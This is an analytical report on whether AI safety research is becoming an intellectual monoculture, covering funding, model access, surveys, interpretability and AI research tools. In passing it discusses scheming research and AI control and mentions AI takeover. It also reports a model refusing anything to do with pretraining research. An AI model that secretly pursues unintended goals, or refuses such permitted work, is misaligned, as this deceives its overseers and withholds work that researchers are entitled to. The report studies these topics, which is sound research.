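Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers in their data for risks that appear once people are using a product, such as bad medical advice, misinformation and manipulation. Only 4% of company papers dealt with these risks, which Strauss and colleagues blame on commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. Commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because the figure for universities, which have no products to protect, was only 6%. The search used keywords in titles and abstracts and may have missed relevant papers from both companies and universities.

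Some disagreement within companies may also go unpublished. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through papers looking for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish.

### The divide between safety and ethics

AI ethics, a field neighbouring AI safety, studies harms such as biased hiring software. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two fields are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors by the same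 method and linked any two who had written a paper together.

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If authors had chosen their partners at random, the figure would have been about 51%.

The real divide is probably smaller, because 51% of these authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics authors', were with people in their own field. These numbers imply 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, so 491 out of 591 were within a field, which matches the 83.1% figure. The calculation therefore had only two groups. Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field, and both choices hide a lot of overlap.

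Their other results are weaker. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% after shuffling. A few prolific people evidently connect the whole network, whatever they work on.

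The study provides little evidence about whether safety researchers agree with one another, because co-authors can disagree about most things outside their paper, and researchers can share assumptions without having met. It also covers only conference papers, and many safety researchers publish elsewhere.

### What leading figures believe

In a February 2026 survey, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answer was 25%, the middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. People who think the same danger deserves their careers can evidently differ widely on how likely it is.

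The summit's attendees agreed more closely on timing. The middle half of their estimates for when there would be an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of jobs fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of answers to a similar question ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Part of the gap arises because the 2023 question was about all jobs and AI progressed a great deal between the two surveys. Even so, the attendees seem to have shared a view of the future that most AI researchers did not hold in 2023. Their agreement alone does not show groupthink, since people can also agree because the evidence is good.

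One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, recommended essays by prominent members of the group, and then polled the attendees. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them. This is a fair answer about the essays, but it does not address the choice of guests.

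Forty-three of the 59 attendees wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. On average, the attendees wanted slightly less effort on the field's founding concern, that AI systems will themselves take over.

### The comparison with ape-language research

The most specific charge of shared bias comes from a 2025 paper on AI scheming, discussed in Transformer. Scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares research on scheming to attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. Some of those researchers reported that chimpanzees could form sentences in sign language, but critics who studied film of the sessions concluded that the animals were mostly imitating their teachers.

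According to the paper, people who study scheming could fall into the same trap. Because they worry about AI turning against its developers, they may see it too readily in ambiguous results. A small, overlapping set of authors from a "tight-knit community" also wrote most of the papers, which makes colleagues less likely to object. The paper argues that scheming is a serious enough risk to need better evidence.

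This is a good reason to check the findings, but it does not show that any are wrong. Checking is also easier than it was with apes. An ape experiment took years and depended on a few animals, while a sceptic with access to the same model can repeat a test in an afternoon and change the wording to see whether the behaviour persists. The concern is more serious for models that only their developers can use.

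### How the field checks its work

Transformer argues that safety researchers have built a separate community and lost some of the protections of academic science. Many publish first on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where new members must earn the trust of existing ones. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Academics who study language software complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing existing methods.

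Researchers mostly defend leaving peer review on the grounds that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also poor, since overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Leaving it may therefore have harmed AI safety less than it would harm a field like medicine.

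Speed is also a reason to hire friends. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, said that it was much easier to hire someone you already know than a stranger from the internet. This makes sense for any one job, but if every small organisation does it, outsiders have little chance of being hired.

Others in the community worry more about politics. They argue that people around Berkeley rarely meet conservatives, judges or financiers, whose support they would need for new laws. Some in those groups might be natural allies, since they already distrust unaccountable power. This argument relies mostly on personal impressions, and it applies less well to London or Brussels.

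### Open disputes

Events in 2026 suggest that not everyone in the field agrees. Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns, in a post that got 159 million views. That same week, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

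In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems on their own. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it was trying to show a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The dispute was partly among former allies, since most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community.

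The dispute is strong evidence that safety researchers disagree about strategy, but much weaker evidence that they disagree about the underlying danger, because people on both sides believe AI could kill everyone.

### Researchers from outside the community

Many researchers now come to AI safety by other routes, and they are more likely to bring different assumptions. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a count in which a language model classified papers by title and abstract. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a visible connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (about 16%) in 2026. The true share is somewhat higher, because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and only part of each paper.

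Funding that doesn't come from universities or companies is still concentrated. Across all eight years, 120 papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, while only 10 acknowledged the next most common philanthropic funder.

The growth is also uneven across topics. Many of the 2,328 safety papers are on problems that also interest other computer scientists, such as how to stop users from tricking a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and 9 are about AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do if it worked against its users. Researchers publish much of their work on these topics outside conferences, so the counts miss much of it. Still, the counts suggest that newcomers have diversified some parts of the field much more than others, and that a fairly small group may still do most of the work on the topics that most worried the field's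 founders.

### A change of course in interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by looking at what happens inside it. It was the largest topic among the conference papers, with 657. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to break a model down into parts that people can understand.

Critics had described this branch as a fashion spread by money and social ties. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic funders. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe pointed to students' need for advisers, funders' need for grantees, and free pizza.

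Google DeepMind was the first of the two big companies to change direction. In March 2025 its interpretability team reported that a popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, was worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team also said it would put less work into the tool. Late that year the company pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, according to Transformer.

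Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, so the team turned to work that could improve safety sooner.

Both companies had invested years in the approach and moved away from it when their own results were disappointing. This counts against the view that researchers in the field cannot change their minds. The year between the two decisions could mean that Anthropic was slow, but it may also have been useful for one group to keep trying what another had given up, as in Zollman's simulations.

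Still, this was a fairly easy change, because the researchers kept their employers and most of their skills and moved to more practical work on the same subject. They would find it much harder to accept evidence that advanced AI was easy to control, because their funding and careers depend partly on the belief that it is not. So far the change has come from two companies, while training programmes have prepared many newcomers for mechanistic interpretability. The topics those newcomers work on over the next few years will show whether the rest of the field can move as well.

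## How far the industrial comparison applies to AI safety

AI safety research is growing, unlike the industries that geographers call locked in, so the question is whether it already has the kinds of ties, beliefs and interests that later made industrial clusters rigid. Journalists and researchers have described the field's dependence on AI companies and a small circle of funders. The parallels with the Ruhr, Detroit and other regions are this report's inferences, as are the judgements about where those parallels fail.

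### Dependence on AI companies

Functional lock-in developed in the Ruhr because suppliers worked to the drawings of one steel group and never learned to find other customers. Safety researchers outside the AI companies depend on those companies for the models they study and for many of the AI tools they use.

*Model access for third parties*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that giving outsiders access to models should be one of the field's top priorities. In late June, companies were not selling their strongest internal models, and the post's author knew of almost no outside safety group that could use them. Companies also restrict the models they release. One researcher replied that safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for work on AI control. Another found that Anthropic's Claude Fable refused anything to do with pretraining, the first stage of building a model, but a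 third had used it on similar work without trouble.

The gap could widen if AI speeds up research. The post cites a forecasting model in which AI makes software research 84 times faster by February 2029 for people with the newest systems, but only 9 times faster for people with systems three months older. The author thinks this overstates the gap, because outsiders will mostly do work that AI speeds up less.

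Dependence also gives researchers a reason not to offend the companies. Testing before release relies on the companies' voluntary cooperation, and a person quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said testers "have to stay on their good side". Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers ran their own access programmes, which let them favour research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less.

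The companies also have some influence over training. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Anthropic runs its own fellowship and supplies many of the mentors for MATS. A student who hopes to work at Anthropic has good reason to learn what its teams work on, much as young people in a steel town learned the steel trades.

An outside safety group usually chooses its own questions and methods, which makes it more like Toyota's suppliers than the Ruhr's. It can do some of its work on openly available models without asking permission. Its staff can also find other jobs fairly easily, because many employers want people who understand machine learning.

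The likely harm also differs, because a testing organisation could keep all its skills and still become reluctant to criticise the companies it tests. Some things protect against this. A METR employee wrote in the discussion that METR usually reports inadequate access when it publishes an evaluation, though what it could say would depend on its agreement with the company. The European Union's code of practice also says that testers should, where appropriate, get the model versions with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI gave METR this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but at the time of the discussion Apollo Research could use Fable only with its restrictions on AI research in place.

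### Shared assumptions about risk and method

In AI safety, the counterpart of the Ruhr managers' wrong forecast would be a shared mistake about which dangers are serious or which methods work. Transformer argues that this is a real risk because research is concentrated on a few topics.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that people outside AI companies are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander also notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed.

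This is good evidence against the theory Alexander criticizes, that companies talk about danger to help their business. It is weaker evidence against an intellectual monoculture. Amodei's 2013 discussion was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings drew many of today's researchers into the field, so it also shows how old some of these ties are. People can also be right that AI is dangerous but wrong about how. The survey figures do not show whether scheming deserves more attention than the danger of people using AI to seize power, or whether current tests would detect either.

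In AI safety, as in the Ruhr, people's beliefs are hard to separate from their interests, although the belief that AI could kill everyone is much less comforting than the belief that steel would recover. Researchers could also overestimate or underestimate the danger, either by missing signs that AI is easier to control than they expected or by preparing for one danger and overlooking another.

Like Berlin's funeral directors, who rarely displayed modern coffins, a group that tests only for scheming will learn little about anything else. This matters less if other groups look for other dangers, which the many newcomers to the field make more likely.

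### Funders, companies and research groups

In AI safety, the counterpart of the Ruhr's political lock-in would be an alliance of donors, AI companies and the research groups that depend on them.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could bring these groups closer together. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Much of the money may go to causes such as global health, but if 1% of the total went to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion, more than five times what Coefficient Giving spent on advanced AI in about two years.

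A donor who still holds Anthropic shares could lose money if a research group persuaded governments to restrict the company. Politicians in Asturias had a similar conflict of interest when they sat on the boards of coal and steel companies.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donors could shape the field this way without intending to. It predicts that donations from Anthropic's employees will converge enough to influence which work gets funded because the employees, despite their diverse views, share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. It is too early to check this prediction, since many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

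Safety funders control no resource comparable to land in the Ruhr, although AI companies do control access to their best models. Researchers rejected by the main donors can apply to a government or university, and the post on the Effective Altruism Forum lists growing government funding as something that works against lock-in. The supposed allies also criticise one another in public, as they did in the protest outside Anthropic.

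A dominant funder might even make change easier, though not necessarily for the better. Several groups had to agree before the Ruhr could change course, but a foundation can change its priorities with one decision, and many of the organizations it funds will follow.

Relying on a few donors also exposes the field to their losses. Some non-profits suffered badly when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its promised grants disappeared. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that Anthropic money should be safer because the company sells a real product and nobody could reclaim donations of honestly earned shares. A fall in Anthropic's share price would still reduce future gifts.

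### What makes lock-in more or less likely

AI safety research lacks much of what held the old industries in place. A steelworks can make little besides steel, while a safety team can drop a project and start another on the same computers. Researchers change employers easily and publish online within days. The field is also taking in many newcomers, and in Swedish regions it was newcomers who did most to change the mix of industries. New AI models come out every few months, so researchers have to keep revising their tests.

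These advantages have limits. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer, so safety research that needs such a model depends on somebody's investment in fixed capital. People who move between the same few organisations may take the same assumptions with them. The field's growth helps less if training programmes choose people who already agree with the field, as March warned about recruits in his simulated company. A new model can also make a test obsolete without challenging the assumption behind the test.

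The best reason to expect lock-in in AI safety is that a wrong research programme loses no customers. GM's managers explained away their lost sales for years, but the losses eventually forced them to act. Supporters of a safety method that does not work can continue for as long as someone funds them, and the method may fail visibly only once AI systems are capable enough to defeat it.

Suppose a flawed method has a 2% chance of failing visibly in any year with present systems, and a sound method never fails. If we initially think a method is equally likely to be flawed or sound, five years without a visible failure should lower our estimate of the chance that it is flawed only from 50% to 47%. Researchers can learn faster by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the method finds it, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

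None of this shows that AI safety is locked in under Liebowitz and Margolis's strict test, which requires naming a better research programme that the field could have adopted sooner.

### Whether geography is the cause

Transformer attributes groupthink in AI safety partly to funders and researchers living and working in the same few buildings in a handful of cities. But industrial firms in different places sometimes had the same blind spot, as carmakers in Detroit and Europe did.

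A dispersed field could come to agree in other ways. If one funder supports groups on three continents, they all have reason to propose projects it likes. People who trained under the same mentors take similar methods wherever they settle, and an online forum lets people who have never met read the same essays.

Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide between AI safety and AI ethics to separate conferences, funding and university departments rather than physical distance. When they removed the 400 authors with the most ties from the data, the share of collaborations within a single field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. Whether these well-connected authors keep working with both fields may matter more than where they live.

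To separate these causes, researchers could compare people who share a city but not a funder with people who share a funder but not a city. If those with the same funder agreed more, funding would be the more likely cause. But funders may choose people who already agree with them, so the researchers would also need to know what each person believed before their first grant.

### AI tools and the range of research topics

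People might also come to agree because they use the same AI tools. Recent studies differ on whether such tools narrow research, partly because they measure different things, and none examines AI safety separately.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues) studied 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025, of which 310,957 used AI. It used a language model to position papers so that similar topics were close together, then measured how far each sample of papers spread from its centre. Papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than the others, and the main reason seemed to be that they concentrated on topics with plentiful data. Yet scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. Each scientist therefore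 had a good reason to use AI even if it narrowed the field, much as no member of March's company had a reason to learn slowly.

Most of these papers used older kinds of machine learning, and Hao and colleagues left out computer science. Papers that share a method would look somewhat alike anyway. The study is therefore weak evidence about how chatbots affect a field like AI safety.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested newer tools by giving AI research agents five related papers at a time and asking for new ideas. They collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Two AI ideas in the same area were on average 0.554 apart on a similar map, compared with 0.599 for two human papers. Ideas from two different language models were 0.570 apart, so using several models recovered only about a third of the missing variety. The AI ideas also stayed closer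 to the papers they started from than later human work did. They were more concentrated than the human papers in all of the 12 fields except mathematics.

Four of the five models were fairly small, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the most capable of them, produced the narrowest range of ideas. However, no researcher had selected or improved the ideas, and models have advanced since then. When people work with AI, the effect seems to be smaller. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a review of 19 studies which found that AI use made ideas slightly more alike, especially when the task was tightly defined.

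Narrowing across whole fields is much harder to find. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics, and an apparent fall in medicine and biology came largely from standard wording about things like licences. Computer science narrowed steadily from 2015, though slightly more slowly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the narrowing to researchers crowding into popular subjects such as deep learning.

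Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found that research by 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists had broadened somewhat. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022, and papers became more evenly spread across topics. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI use explored more, but they had already done so before AI tools became common, so AI may not be the cause.

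These results are compatible because only 0.75% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' data used AI, so those papers could be narrower without making science as a whole narrower. AI tools seem to suggest a smaller range of ideas than people do, but there is little sign yet that this has narrowed whole fields. The trend in computer science is the evidence closest to AI safety, and it suggests that a fashionable subject can narrow a field even without AI tools.

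AI could also make researchers' standards more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI use can change the conclusions scientists draw, and that AI-written peer reviews already affect the criteria applied to all papers. If reviewers of safety papers rely on the same few models, authors with different funders in different cities could still be judged by the same criteria. AI safety has the additional problem that researchers may be taking advice from the models they are supposed to check.

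### Telling justified agreement from monoculture

Agreement is more convincing when people reached it independently. Suppose five experts, each right 70% of the time, all answer yes to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. If they judged independently, the odds that they are right are about 69 to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds are only 7 to 3.

The signs below are inferences from the industrial cases and experiments, and most of them would require new data.

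| What to observe | If agreement is justified | If it is a monoculture |
|---|---|---|
| How often outsiders' results change priorities | About as often as equally good results from insiders | Rarely, or only after an insider repeats the work |
| Whether people with other funders and teachers agree | They mostly reach similar conclusions | Views depend on the funder or training programme |
| How researchers treat surprising results | They say in advance what would change their minds, and then change them | They explain away each surprise afterwards |
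| What happens to people who disagree | They still get grants and jobs if their work is good | They leave or keep quiet |

Counting how often outsiders change priorities could mislead, because some outside work deserves to be ignored. Judges could first rate results without knowing who produced them, as in Burt's study of managers' ideas. Researchers could then compare how often the best outside results and insiders' results of similar quality changed a funder's or team's plans within a year.

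The evidence so far is mixed. Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their interpretability work because of their own results, so these changes do not show that outside criticism influenced the companies. Academics complain that newcomers keep reinventing existing methods, which suggests that outside results often go unread. But the survey Alexander cites shows that many academics without company ties share the basic concern, although it does not show how they came to hold it.

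These signs may also differ from one question to another. The February 2026 summit survey suggests that a field can have a monoculture about when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about how dangerous it will be.
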